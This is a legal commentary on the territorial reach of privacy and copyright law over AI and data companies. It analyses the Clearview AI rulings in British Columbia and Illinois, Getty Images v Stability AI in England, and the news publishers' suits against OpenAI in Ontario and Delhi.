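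British Columbia's privacy statute has no equivalent of article 3 of the GDPR, which defines territorial scope. Canada's constitution sets the limit instead. A province's law can apply to an outsider only if the province has a "real and substantial connection", also called a "sufficient connection", with the outsider. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the test in *Unifund*, a 2003 insurance case, and confirmed it in *Sharp*, a 2023 securities fraud case. A court examines the relationship among the province, the subject of the law and the company. It also considers "order", meaning comity between jurisdictions, and "fairness" to the outsider. The province need not have the strongest connection of any jurisdiction.

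Justice Iyer considered the periods before and after July 2020 separately. Clearview accepted that it had done business in the province before then, but argued that a few past trials could not subject it to the province's law forever. She replied that a regulator can still make orders about what a company did before it left, including orders restricting its future conduct. In *Sharp*, for example, Quebec's securities regulator had sought five-year bans in 2017 over a scheme that ran from 2011 to 2013, against people who had stopped doing business in Quebec. She also quoted an Alberta judge's remark that the rule of law would mean little if a company could "escape the consequences of that investigation by leaving the jurisdiction".

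Jurisdiction was harder to establish for the period after July 2020, because Clearview no longer had customers in the province and only kept collecting faces from the web. Clearview relied on a 2004 Supreme Court of Canada case about music downloads, which listed the connecting factors as the locations of the content provider, host server, intermediaries and end user. Nobody had shown where Clearview's servers were, or those of Facebook and the other sites it copied, and Clearview's users were outside the province. Justice Iyer thought these factors had become less important, since people can upload or download from anywhere and some servers are virtual.

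She drew instead on *Equustek*, in which the province's courts ordered Google to stop listing the websites of a company accused of passing off a rival's products as its own. Google had no servers or offices in British Columbia, but an appeal judge found that its crawler gathered information there. On this approach, collecting information in the province is itself a connecting factor, even for a company with no customers or equipment there.

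Clearview said that its crawler collected images regardless of location, so any collection from British Columbia was incidental. Justice Iyer drew the opposite conclusion. Because the business depends on gathering faces worldwide and Clearview said it could not leave the province out, she considered access to British Columbia "essential to its operation". This is the least convincing step in the judgment, since Clearview needs a very large database but would lose little without one province of about five million residents. Her stronger reason was that, if the law did not apply, any company that gathers personal information with a global search engine would be immune from the province's privacy law, however many residents it recorded.

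Clearview warned that a single photograph from British Columbia would now be enough to bring a company under the province's law. Justice Iyer answered that the case concerned systematic collection for a database that the company exploited commercially, and that had grown from three billion images to 30 billion by 2023. She did not say how much collection is needed for the law to apply. She was also untroubled that every other jurisdiction could make the same claim. The Supreme Court had accepted in *Sharp* that several regulators may pursue one scheme, and had quoted a description of this as "a feature, not a flaw".

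British Columbia's test is a form of effects-based jurisdiction, and it may cover more companies than the GDPR because it does not require a link to monitoring. The GDPR requires that link for foreign companies without European customers. A developer that scrapes the web to train a language model also gathers residents' personal information systematically, so it would have difficulty distinguishing itself from Clearview on that point. Thompson and Macklin (2026), in *BC Court of Appeal affirms extraterritorial reach of BC privacy law*, advise companies that scrape the web or hold AI training data about Canadians to review their position. But a court would also weigh how sensitive the information was and what the developer did with it, and few kinds of data are as sensitive as faces.

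The court also upheld the commissioner's findings that Clearview had broken the law. The statute lets companies use some "publicly available" information without consent. The regulation gives magazines, books and newspapers as examples, and the court accepted that social media pages are different because their users write them. It also held that Clearview's own purpose was commercial, not law enforcement, even though it sold to the police.

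Alberta's commissioner made a similar order, and a court there held in May 2025 that the province's law applied to Clearview. The judge was more sympathetic to Clearview's argument that the consent rules restricted freedom of expression too much, but left the order in place because the company's purpose was unreasonable.

Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada on 20 April 2026 for permission to appeal in the British Columbia case. The court had not ruled by early June, according to its docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026). If the order survives, the province can easily keep Clearview from selling there, since it can act against local customers. It would have more trouble making the company delete faces from servers abroad. After Google lost *Equustek* in Canada in 2017, a federal court in California ruled that the Canadian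 order was unenforceable in the United States.

### What Clearview did for Illinois

Clearview told the Canadian commissioners that it could not obey their demands to stop collecting and delete images of people in Canada, because a photograph does not show whether the person in it was in Canada or lives there. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, similarly told France that nobody can tell from a public photo whether a person is a French citizen. The GDPR protects people in the EU whatever their citizenship, so his objection was irrelevant, but it is still hard to identify those people from photos.

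McEvoy had seen what Clearview told a federal court in Illinois in 2020, when it was trying to avoid an injunction. Clearview said it had voluntarily changed its practices to avoid including data from the state's residents. It was already blocking pictures from Illinois and making no new vectors from them, and it would refuse to run a search if the uploaded photograph's metadata placed it in Illinois. Residents could ask it to exclude their pictures, and it was closing the accounts of every customer based in the state.

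In September 2021 McEvoy asked why Clearview could not do the same for British Columbia. The company replied that this "simply cannot be done" and that in Illinois it had only used "very rough proxies" for location. He concluded that this was "not a question of cannot but rather will not". Alberta's commissioner rejected the claim for the same reason in *Order P2021-12*. Clearview had also weakened its case during the investigation by offering to try to limit its use of images it could identify as Canadian if the commissioners suspended their work and did not publish the report.

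Clearview was right that the proxies were rough. They would have missed any picture with no clue to its location, so the same measures could have left many British Columbia residents in the database. But the order required Clearview's best efforts, and McEvoy expected at least the Illinois safeguards. Clearview complained on appeal that the order did not say whether those safeguards would be enough. Justice Iyer thought it reasonable to make the company work that out with the commissioner, since it had never explained why it could not take similar steps.

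This finding is in some tension with her finding on jurisdiction, which relied on Clearview's statement that it could not exclude the province. The two are compatible because Clearview could exclude some people from its service without restricting where it crawled. The Illinois measures mostly took effect after the crawler had found a picture, by preventing Clearview from making a vector of it or returning it in a search.

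Illinois and British Columbia differed mainly in their laws. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act allows residents to sue for $1,000 or $5,000 per violation, and other American states must honour an Illinois court's judgment. Clearview is headquartered in New York, so a successful plaintiff could pursue its assets there.

### The American class action

American plaintiffs have still struggled to get money from Clearview. They sued after *The New York Times* reported on the company in January 2020, and a judicial panel sent eleven of the cases to a federal court in Illinois. In the first settlement talks, in 2022, Clearview could not afford a large immediate payment, which suggests that European regulators might have had trouble collecting €95.7 million even with an American court's help.

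The two sides agreed that the plaintiffs would receive the equivalent of a 23 per cent stake in Clearview. They would be paid if the company went public or someone bought it. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake, or demand 17 per cent of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else in the country one. The agreement put no new limits on what Clearview could do. The district court approved it in March 2025.

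On 13 July 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit set aside the approval of the settlement. Judge Hamilton (2026), in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, wrote that the payment in equity and the lack of an injunction were acceptable. He wrote that larger payments for some states might also be reasonable, because their laws differ and only the Illinois claims rested on a statute aimed at biometric data. But everyone who agreed to the division on the plaintiffs' behalf came from a state that would receive larger payments, and nobody represented only the people who would receive a single share. The court sent the case back without requiring any new settlement to resemble the old one.

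## Getty Images v Stability AI: a model trained outside the United Kingdom

Clearview could leave its European fines unpaid because it had no office or money in Europe. Stability AI could not have done the same in Britain, because it is an English company with offices in London. People in the UK could also use its image generator, Stable Diffusion. When Getty Images, an American picture agency, sued Stability in London in January 2023, the High Court clearly had jurisdiction over the company. Getty still had to give up its main copyright claim because it could not show that Stability had trained the model in the UK.

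### Why the place of copying matters

Copyright is a set of separate national rights. Treaties oblige most countries to protect foreign authors, so a photograph taken in New York has copyright in Britain as well as in the United States. But British copyright restricts only copying done in the UK. If a British company copies the photograph in Oregon, American law applies because the copying happens there. Getty therefore had to prove that Stability trained and developed Stable Diffusion in the UK, as Freshfields' *High Court refuses Stability AI's application for summary judgment* explains.

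Mrs Justice Smith's (2025) trial judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* describes the extensive copying involved in training an image model. Every version of Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a dataset that a German non-profit compiled from a public archive of the web. It lists 5.85 billion web addresses with captions but contains no pictures, so anyone who trains on it must first download the pictures. Stability said it stored the downloads on a cluster of computers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS), then copied them briefly into the memory of the training chips. It admitted that at least some of the pictures came from Getty's websites.

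A company that rents computers from AWS picks a "region", which determines which data centres do the work. That choice therefore also determines which country's copyright law covers the copies made during training.

### The dispute over location

In July 2023 Stability asked the court to reject the training claim without a trial. Getty had pleaded its case on location in a single paragraph. It invited the court to infer that someone had downloaded its pictures in the UK, because many of Stability's developers, including its lead developer for generative AI, lived and worked there.

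Emad Mostaque, Stability's founder and its chief executive at the time, replied that nobody who had worked on the model was in the UK. He had asked his staff to check with the employees concerned or their managers. The AWS cluster was in the United States, and the two outside researchers who used it to develop the model, Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, lived outside the UK. Another witness said that the London office had ordinary laptops and none of the racks of chips that training requires.

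Getty used Mostaque's interviews against him. In August 2022 he said that some of the LAION team were Stability employees, and that the company had fast-tracked UK residency for programmers from Russia and Ukraine. That December he said on a podcast about Stable Diffusion that he had brought Ukrainian developers to the UK. He did not address either interview in his witness statements.

The AWS bills also showed small charges for moving data between American data centres and the London region. Stability's witness was confident that the charges were not for moving training data but had "yet to determine exactly what they relate to". Getty's expert, Professor Farid, said the transfers could have included a large number of images. He also thought it likely that developers had done some of the work on laptops or desktop computers, and that a model of this kind would take nine months or more to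 develop. Mostaque said work on Stable Diffusion had started in late May 2022, less than three months before its release.

On 1 December 2023 the judge let the claim go to trial. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, she remarked that Stability's evidence would strongly support a finding at trial that no training had taken place in the UK. But Getty needed only a real prospect of success at this stage, and in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (Smith, 2023) she listed several matters that needed fuller investigation, including the London transfers and the whereabouts of the Russian and Ukrainian programmers.

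Getty pursued the training claim through most of the trial in June 2025, arguing that its works had reached British servers during training, according to Carpmaels & Ransford's *Getty v Stability AI*. Shortly before closing submissions, it accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK and abandoned the claim. In a letter of 20 June, it said the decision reflected "the impact of oral evidence". It also dropped a claim about infringing pictures that the model had generated, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. With those two claims abandoned, a claim about copying from Getty's database also ended.

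The judge therefore never decided whether training on unlicensed pictures infringes British copyright. She also made no finding about where the training took place, since Getty no longer said it was in the UK and Stability had not asked for a ruling. In December 2025, in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (Smith, 2025), she dismissed the abandoned claims and had the order record that Getty had pursued them as far as closing submissions. She wanted to prevent anyone, in Britain or abroad, from later suggesting that a court had ruled on them.

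According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, she also ordered Getty to pay 69.4 per cent of Stability's total costs, including £4,395,656.89 on account. Those costs cover far more than the dispute over location, but they indicate the risk a copyright owner takes by suing before knowing where the copying happened. The developer knows which data centres it used, but the owner has to infer this from interviews and job titles until the court orders disclosure.

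Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry* reports that Getty afterwards urged governments to adopt stronger transparency rules. Such rules could have saved Getty most of this expense if they covered where a model was trained as well as the data used, but they would not have given Getty a claim in Britain over copies made in America.

The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concludes that a developer can avoid British copyright law by training its model abroad. That is right about the copying itself, but the copying is still subject to copyright law where it takes place. Getty is also suing Stability in the United States, where Stability says it trained the model. Training abroad still gives developers an important advantage, because they can choose a country that allows more copying than Britain does.

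### The second route: importing an article

Getty's one remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 distinguishes primary infringement, such as making a copy, from secondary infringement, which means dealing in copies that somebody else may have made. The secondary rules can apply to copies made abroad. If a foreign printer produces unlicensed copies of a British novel and ships them to London, the printing takes place outside the UK, but importing the books can still infringe British copyright.

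To succeed in this way against Stability, Getty had to establish four things:

1. Stable Diffusion is an "article".
2. Someone imported it into the UK other than for private and domestic use (section 22), or Stability dealt with it in one of the ways listed in section 23, which include distributing it in the course of a business.
3. It is an "infringing copy". For an import, section 27(3) asks whether "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement".
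4. Stability knew this or had reason to believe it.

Section 27(3) is unusual because the court has to treat an imported article as if it had been made in Britain. The importer therefore cannot rely on the copying having been lawful where it took place. If the provision covered AI models, a developer could not escape British copyright by training in Oregon and then distributing the weights in Britain.

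Stability argued that an article must be a physical object and that weights sent over the internet are only information. The judge rejected this in her judgment of 4 November 2025. The word "article" is vague, so she read it with section 17, under which copying includes "storing the work in any medium by electronic means". In 1988 that medium would have been a floppy disk or magnetic tape. Courts normally read statutes to cover new technology, and she thought Parliament would have wanted to protect authors when someone makes an electronic copy of a work and passes it on electronically.

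Her description of cloud storage as having no physical form is odd, since the files are on disks in a data centre, but her conclusion does not depend on it. Someone who downloads a film from a foreign server ends up with the same unauthorised copy as someone who buys it on disk from abroad. A law that covered only disks would therefore now be nearly useless against imported copies.

Stability had published the weights of some versions on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The judge found that downloading these versions to a computer in the UK amounted to importing them, and that there had been many downloads, perhaps millions. Under section 27(3), it did not matter whether Stability or the user had imported them. She also found that Stability had distributed these versions in the course of business.

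The judge reached a different conclusion about DreamStudio, Stability's website for generating images. Users send prompts to servers outside the UK, where the model runs, and receive images but never the weights. Getty accepted that this was not importation, and the judge held that such a remote service could never be secondary infringement, however she interpreted the rest of the Act.

Getty also had the stronger argument on knowledge. Stability knew that LAION's datasets came from web pages, that nobody had asked the copyright owners for permission, and that some of the pictures carried Getty's watermark. In an internal chat in June 2022, staff predicted "a ton of noise" over the use of copyrighted data, whether or not that use was legal. After the trial, Stability appears to have conceded that it had the required knowledge if Getty's reading of the Act was correct. The claim over the downloaded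 versions therefore depended almost entirely on whether the weights were an "infringing copy".

### Weights that never contained the pictures

Getty did not say that the weights contained its photographs, and the experts agreed that the weights do not store the training pictures as such. During training, software adds random noise to a picture and the model predicts that noise. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this with different groups of pictures. Each picture has a small influence, and the weights come to represent patterns common to many of them. Stability's expert pointed out that the dataset takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the weights of the first versions take up 3.44 gigabytes, about 64,000 times less.

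This comparison proves that the weights cannot contain all the pictures, but they could still contain some. The experts also agreed that such models can memorise individual images, usually ones that appear many times in the training data, and reproduce them almost exactly. But Getty offered no evidence that Stable Diffusion had memorised any of its works, and said it did not need to.

Getty's argument relied on the word "making" in section 27. Under that section, an article is an infringing copy if making it infringed copyright, or would have done so had it been made in the UK. The section does not expressly require the article to still contain a copy. Both sides agreed that training involved copying the pictures. Getty argued that the copying and the making of the model happened together, so the model was an infringing copy from the moment it existed.

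Getty cited *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case about memory chips in games consoles. A chip contained a copy of Sony's software for a fraction of a second, and Mr Justice Laddie held that it was an infringing copy during that time. He said that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made" and that the definition does not require it to keep the copy. Stability accepted that a fleeting copy is enough, but said the article must have contained a copy at some point, as Sony's chip did and the model's weights did not.

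The judge agreed with Stability. In her view, "infringing copy" keeps some of its ordinary meaning even though section 27 defines it, and an article that has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy. She added that making an intangible article means producing the record that enters the UK, in this case the weights. It does not include the process that determined the weights' values, even if that process involved infringement.

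The strongest support for her conclusion is the word "constituted". The making of the article must itself be an infringement, and an infringement along the way is not enough. Otherwise the provision would be very wide. If a student photocopied a textbook without permission, learned from the photocopy and wrote an original essay, the photocopying might infringe copyright, but hardly anyone would call the essay an infringing copy. Getty could reply that the pictures shaped the weights through calculation, without a human mind in between. That is a real difference, but section 27 does not mention how an article came to resemble or depend on a work.

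Her distinction between training and the record of its result is less convincing. A novelist can finish a story in her head before writing it down, but weights are numbers in a chip's memory from the start. Training changes them there while copies of the pictures pass through the same chips, so it is hard to say where creating the information stops and recording it begins. The distinction may be unnecessary anyway if an infringing copy must at some point have been a copy.

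Getty also relied on the purpose of the Act. Its barrister, Lindsay Lane, stressed the need to stop people from copying works abroad and importing the results into Britain. The judge answered that Parliament cannot have meant section 27 to cover a model that is not an infringing copy. This is circular, because the dispute was about whether the model was an infringing copy. A better answer would be that section 27(3) deals with imported substitutes for the original, such as pirated books, and that Parliament did not consider products made by analysing millions of copies. Whether that omission favours Getty depends on how far a court may apply old words to a new kind of product.

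The ruling does not protect every imported model. A week later a court in Munich found that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and that this amounted to copying. A claimant in London who proved that a model had memorised their works could argue that the model's weights were an infringing copy without disputing the reasoning in Getty.

### The appeal

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025. She said that reasonable lawyers could disagree about the meaning of "infringing copy", that no court had considered how the term applied to an AI model, and that the answer could have far-reaching effects on software more generally. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in the week of 9 November 2026. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026.

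Mills & Reeve, another law firm, expected the appeal to cover whether an infringing copy has to be an actual copy and whether the High Court was right that Stable Diffusion contained none of Getty's works. Popple and Acton (2026) say that the court will not consider the second question, which fits Getty's position at trial. Getty therefore probably has to win by arguing that no stored copy is necessary.

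Getty would then also have to win on section 27(3). Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* points out that the Court of Appeal would have to decide whether making Stable Diffusion in the UK would have infringed Getty's copyright. The abandoned question of whether training infringes would return as a hypothetical. Getty would have a good case, because Stability stored whole pictures without a licence, and the British exception for computer analysis of copyright works covers only non-commercial research.

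But even a complete win for Getty would leave much of the AI industry unaffected. Getty conceded that using a model on a foreign server does not import it, and many leading developers sell access to their models without releasing the weights. They could go on training models and serving British customers from abroad. A developer that published its weights would be exposed to liability, and so might a British business that kept a downloaded copy, since section 23 also covers possessing an infringing copy in the course of a business. On the judge's view of downloads, a foreign company that copied its weights to a British data centre would also be importing them, but it could use a data centre in Ireland instead, with little difference to its customers.

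Getty's trade mark claim, which partly succeeded, concerned the use of its marks in pictures generated for people in the UK, so the place of training was irrelevant. Some versions of Stable Diffusion had generated pictures with distorted copies of the watermarks of Getty or iStock, its stock-photo business. The success has little practical value. Popple and Acton call the findings "limited and historic", and Stability has retired the models. A trade mark claim also does not help a photographer whose picture was used to train a model that leaves out the watermark.

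### Offshore training in British policy

Mills & Reeve note that the High Court's ruling could work against the government's aim of making Britain a global centre of AI development, because a developer that trains abroad can offer its model in the UK without infringing copyright if the weights contain no copies, while one that trains in the UK may have to defend its copying. Slaughter and May observe that most generative models already come from abroad and enter the British market only once finished.

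These facts support a common argument for relaxing copyright, that strict rules drive developers away without earning British artists any money. The argument is fairly good as an account of where training happens, but copyright is only one of the things that determine the location. Stability wanted a very large number of chips and obtained them in American data centres. Nothing in its explanation to the court suggested that it went there to avoid British copyright, and a more permissive law would not by itself have put the same chips in Britain.

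In December 2024 the British government proposed an exception that would let developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners had reserved their rights. The exception would apply only to copying in Britain, so owners would lose a claim against developers who train there and gain none against those who train abroad. Keeping the present law would preserve the claim, but few developers of large models need to face it, because they can train abroad.

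The alternative is to apply the rule to the supply of the model. The EU partly does this by requiring developers that put general-purpose models on its market to have a copyright policy, wherever they trained the models. A similar British rule could cover remote services as well as downloads, whereas Getty's reading of the 1988 Act could cover only downloads.

Stability called it "exorbitant" to apply British copyright to a model trained in the United States, and a supply rule would face the same objection. A developer might have copied every picture lawfully under American law and still be unable to offer its model in Britain. But section 27(3) already puts foreign printers of novels in this position, and Britain would be regulating only what people supply there. The harder problem is that a single training run could have to satisfy the copyright rules of every country where the developer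 wants customers.

Judges are unlikely to create such a rule. Smith quoted Lord Wilberforce's warning that courts interpreting old statutes "cannot fill gaps" by asking what Parliament would have done about a case it never considered. Parliament would have to legislate and decide what a developer must prove about copies it made years earlier in another country.

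## OpenAI in Ontario and Delhi: the argument that the servers are abroad

Getty's main claim against Stability in London failed because Stability's computers were abroad, but only after most of a trial. News organisations in Canada and India sued OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, for training its models on their articles. OpenAI argued much earlier in those cases that the copying and training had happened abroad, but neither the court in Toronto nor the one in Delhi dismissed the case on that ground.

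A company that argues that its servers are abroad may be making either of two objections. The first, to adjudicative jurisdiction, is that the court has no power to hear the claim because the company and the dispute have too little to do with the place. If the court agrees, the claimant can still sue somewhere else. The second, to territorial scope, is that the country's copyright statute does not cover copying done abroad. If that is right, the claim fails under that statute in any court. Getty's case raised only the second objection, because Stability is an English company, while OpenAI raised both.

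### OpenAI's motion in Ontario

Six news organisations, including the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail and the public broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada, sued ten OpenAI companies in the Ontario Superior Court. They allege copyright infringement, breach of their websites' terms of use and unjust enrichment. Hugh Stephens Blog's *No Surprise* reports a further claim that OpenAI bypassed technical measures protecting the sites.

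OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case or leave it to an American court. According to The Canadian Press' *News publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario* (2025), a report by one of the claimants, OpenAI said it was not located in Ontario, did no business there, and had crawled the web and trained its models outside the province.

In *Toronto Star v OpenAI*, decided on 7 November 2025, Justice Kimmel released four of the companies and kept six in the case. The publishers' lawyers list the six in *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)*. The six include OpenAI OpCo LLC, which faces the Indian lawsuit.

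The judge first considered whether the court could hear this type of claim at all. OpenAI argued that the court's power extended only as far as the Copyright Act, which doesn't cover copying abroad. According to a commentary on Barry Sookman's blog, which covers Canadian technology law, she held that the Act's territorial scope was irrelevant to this question. The Superior Court can hear any kind of claim unless legislation, or something like an arbitration agreement, removes that power. This makes sense, because a court needs the power to hear a claim before it can rule that the claim fails.

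### What connected OpenAI to Ontario

Her second question was whether the court had power over the OpenAI companies themselves. Canadian courts answer it with a test from *Van Breda*, a 2012 Supreme Court of Canada case. In a case about a civil wrong, the claimant must show at least one accepted connecting factor:

- The defendant lives or has its home in the province.
- It carries on business there.
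- It committed the wrong there.
- Someone made a contract there that is connected with the dispute.

Courts have since recognised property in the province as a fifth factor. Any one factor creates a presumption that the court has jurisdiction, which the defendant can rebut by showing that the link is too weak. The claimant needs only a "good arguable case" on each factor, and the court judges this largely from the claimant's own allegations. Justice Kimmel found that three factors were present for the six companies.

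The first was that OpenAI carried on business in Ontario. Its activities were entirely virtual. It crawled Canadian websites, used the content to develop its models, offered services to people in the province, advertised, held trademarks and made contracts. The judge relied on *Equustek*, the Google case that British Columbia's Court of Appeal later used against Clearview.

The second was infringement in Ontario. The publishers alleged that OpenAI had scraped articles from computers in Ontario or elsewhere in Canada, sent them abroad, trained its models on them and sold the resulting products to Canadians. The judge relied on *SOCAN*, the music-download case that Clearview cited in its defence. Under that case, Canadian copyright can cover an internet transmission that begins or ends in Canada.

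The third was a contract. The publishers say that OpenAI accepted their websites' terms of use by using the sites, and broke the terms by scraping. A British Columbia court had enforced such terms in 2011 against a company that scraped a property website for commercial purposes and had similar terms on its own site.

OpenAI failed to rebut the presumption. It also failed to persuade the judge to decline the case under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court defer to a more suitable one elsewhere.

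### Where a copy is made

The decision left open whether Canadian copyright covers the training. OpenAI had not used a procedural rule that would have put this question directly to the judge, and she made clear that it could raise the point later. But her finding that OpenAI had arguably infringed copyright in Ontario bears closely on the same question, and Sookman's strongest criticism is of that finding.

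*SOCAN* concerned the right to communicate a work to the public. A communication has a sender and a receiver, so it is natural to say that it happens in both places. But if a bookshop in Toronto posts a novel to Buffalo and the buyer photocopies it there, the copying happens only in Buffalo. The Federal Court of Appeal in *Sirius* (2010) and the Federal Court in *Maier Estate* (2024), neither of which Justice Kimmel mentioned, therefore refused to apply the connection test to the right of reproduction and held that only the place where someone fixes the copy in material form matters. On that view, copying articles from a Canadian website onto an American server does not infringe Canadian copyright.

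The publishers could reply that a web server has to copy a page into memory before sending it, so a crawler causes some copying in Canada. But the publisher's own machine makes that copy, as it does for every reader. The publishers would have to show that their terms of use made the copy unlawful when the visitor was OpenAI's crawler, and that such a brief copy matters. The copy would also be an odd basis for a claim about the large collection of articles that OpenAI kept and used.

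Sookman also objects to the other two factors. In *Chevron* (2015) and *H.M.B. Holdings* (2021), he writes, the Supreme Court confirmed that carrying on business requires a physical presence, which OpenAI did not have. He thinks the judge accepted the contract too easily, because she did not ask whether OpenAI knew about the terms or how a crawler could accept them. In 2016 the Federal Court refused to enforce terms that a news publisher had not brought to its subscribers' attention.

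The contract claim depends much less on where OpenAI stored the articles. If the terms forbid scraping, the scraping is the breach, wherever the copies end up. OpenAI argues that the Copyright Act displaces this claim and the one for unjust enrichment, a question the judge also left for later.

### The appeal, and a different answer for Meta

The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026), so the publishers can pursue their claims in Ontario. They have not yet proved any of these claims.

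Eleven days later, on 24 November, the Federal Court dealt with a similar defence in *Clare v Meta*, a class action proposed by four authors over the training of Meta's Llama models. Sookman reports that Justice Gagné struck out their statement of claim. *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026), a news item from the writing-software company Entangled Text, reports that the judge did so because the copying and training had happened in the United States.

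The two rulings are compatible. The Ontario courts decided that they could hear the publishers' claims, while the Federal Court decided that the authors' claim could not succeed. OpenAI can now make Meta's argument in Ontario, where judges do not have to follow the federal courts but will probably take their decisions seriously. The publishers' allegations also cover more than training, including the sale of products in Canada and the terms of use. Meta has made the same argument against authors' lawsuits in British Columbia and Quebec, most recently at a hearing in October, so other Canadian courts may soon address it.

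### Whether the Delhi court could hear the suit

In November 2024, ANI, one of India's largest news agencies, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court. It claimed that OpenAI had copied and stored ANI's articles to train the models behind ChatGPT (the "training claim") and that ChatGPT reproduced those articles in its answers (the "output claim"). ANI asked for an interim injunction, an order to restrain OpenAI until the trial.

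On the first day of the case, the Delhi High Court asked whether Indian courts had jurisdiction when OpenAI's servers were in the United States. In his judgment of 24 July 2026, *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OpCo LLC* (Delhi High Court, 2026), Justice Amit Bansal split this into two questions: whether his court could hear the suit, and whether the Indian Copyright Act applied to training on foreign servers.

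The first part was easy because section 62(2) of the Act lets a copyright owner sue where the owner lives or does business, and ANI's registered office is in Delhi. This test depends only on the claimant, so ANI would have met it even if OpenAI had never done anything in India.

The judge's second ground was the general rules of civil procedure, which let a claimant sue where the defendant does business or where part of the dispute arose. OpenAI accepted that it offered its service to users across India, and ChatGPT had given ANI the disputed answers in Delhi. OpenAI pointed out that its terms of use send disputes to courts in San Francisco. ANI replied that it was suing over infringement, not over its contract as a user, and that a contract could not remove its statutory right to sue at home. The judge did not discuss the terms separately.

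OpenAI's better argument was that ANI had to establish jurisdiction for each claim. An answer shown in Delhi may infringe copyright in India, but that does not mean Indian law applies to training done in America.

### The chain of events

OpenAI said that it stored and processed its training data in the United States and that the Indian Act does not apply outside India. The judge agreed that the Act could not apply abroad, but did not think he would be applying it abroad in this case. In his view, storing ANI's articles on American servers was "a terminal step in the chain of events" that began when OpenAI accessed the articles from India and continued when it transmitted them abroad. Nothing in the Act, he said, required him to consider that last step alone. If he did, infringers could evade Indian copyright by carrying out that step on a foreign server.

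Adarsh Ramanujan, a lawyer and one of the court's two independent advisers, had proposed much the same approach. He said the court should look at training as a whole, including accessing data in India and transmitting it from there. The judge's version answers the location defence more directly than anything in the Ontario decision, because it addresses the scope of the statute. It is also open to several objections.

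The Act gives owners the exclusive right to reproduce a work, which includes storing it electronically. Storage is the last step in the judge's chain, and it happened in America. The earlier steps are a crawler visiting public pages and ANI's articles travelling over the internet, and the judge did not explain which of these infringes copyright. A reader in Toronto who saves an ANI article on a laptop also completes a chain that began in India, but few people would expect Indian copyright law to govern that copy. The argument therefore needs some limit, such as the scale of the copying or its commercial purpose. British Columbia's Court of Appeal relied on similar considerations against Clearview.

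Evasion is a real concern, because a developer can choose where to keep its data much more easily than a printer can move a press. But OpenAI is an American company that used servers in the United States, and it did not move the copying out of India to escape Indian law.

Two earlier decisions of the same court gave the judge some support. In *Blueberry Books*, Amazon said that the alleged infringement took place only in the United States. The court did not accept this, but mainly because the facts were in dispute and it did not want to rely on one side's account. In the ANI case, OpenAI described the location of the training as undisputed, and the judge assumed that the articles were on American servers.

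In *Neetu Singh*, the court held that the owner of some course materials could sue over copies on Telegram even though Telegram kept its servers in Singapore. The judge thought this reasoning applied fully to OpenAI. But as he noted, the copies in *Neetu Singh* were circulating within the court's territory. OpenAI's training data stayed on its servers, and Indian users received only ChatGPT's answers.

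The judge's last reason was that the training claim could not be separated from the output claim, because ChatGPT's answers depend on its training and people receive them in Delhi. This is a better link with India than the crawling, but a later finding in the same judgment complicates it. OpenAI pointed out that ANI's 14 sample articles dated from August or September 2024, while the models had learned from material no later than April 2024. The judge found that ChatGPT had probably looked these articles up online when answering, a technique called retrieval, which ANI had not pleaded. So the answers that helped to connect the training with India probably did not come from training on those articles.

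### What became of Getty in Delhi

The Delhi court's other adviser, Professor Arul George Scaria, thought that the court could hear the suit but agreed with OpenAI about the scope of the statute. He said that if the entire training process happened abroad, accessing data from India did not bring it under Indian copyright. He noted that in the English case, Getty had not pressed its training claim because the training took place elsewhere.

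The judge recorded this point but did not answer it when he decided the location issue. He had little need to, because an abandoned claim produces no ruling for another court to consider. Mrs Justice Smith had not considered whether a chain of events beginning in Britain would be enough, so the Delhi court did not contradict any English decision on that question.

Scaria's position also shows that the two location questions are separate. In his view, the Delhi court should have heard ANI's training claim and then rejected it because the Act did not cover it.

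### OpenAI wins on fair dealing

The judge rejected OpenAI's argument about location but refused the injunction. The claim about ChatGPT's answers failed because they did not reproduce a substantial part of ANI's articles when he compared them as whole works.

The training claim got further. OpenAI admitted that training involved at least temporary storage of ANI's articles, and the judge held that the reproduction right covers temporary as well as permanent copies. OpenAI therefore needed an exception, and it found one in section 52(1)(a) of the Act, which permits fair dealing with a work for "private or personal use, including research".

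According to *From CCH to ChatGPT* on Michael Geist's blog, Justice Bansal's reading of this exception rested largely on *CCH*, a 2004 decision of the Supreme Court of Canada about a law library. That court treated fair dealing as a right of users that judges should not read narrowly, and held that it could cover lawyers doing research for profit. Justice Bansal accepted that commercial research could qualify in India too. He then decided in OpenAI's favour on whether it had used the articles only for training, whether the use harmed ANI commercially and whether ChatGPT served the public interest. He decided the second point largely on the basis that ANI had offered no evidence of lost subscribers or revenue. Bar and Bench's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* reports that he also gave weight to the public availability of ANI's material.

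These findings are provisional and do not bind the judge at trial, as Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* points out. ANI could bring evidence of lost business by then, and OpenAI could argue again that the Act does not cover its servers. Soon after the ruling, Geist thought an appeal was likely.

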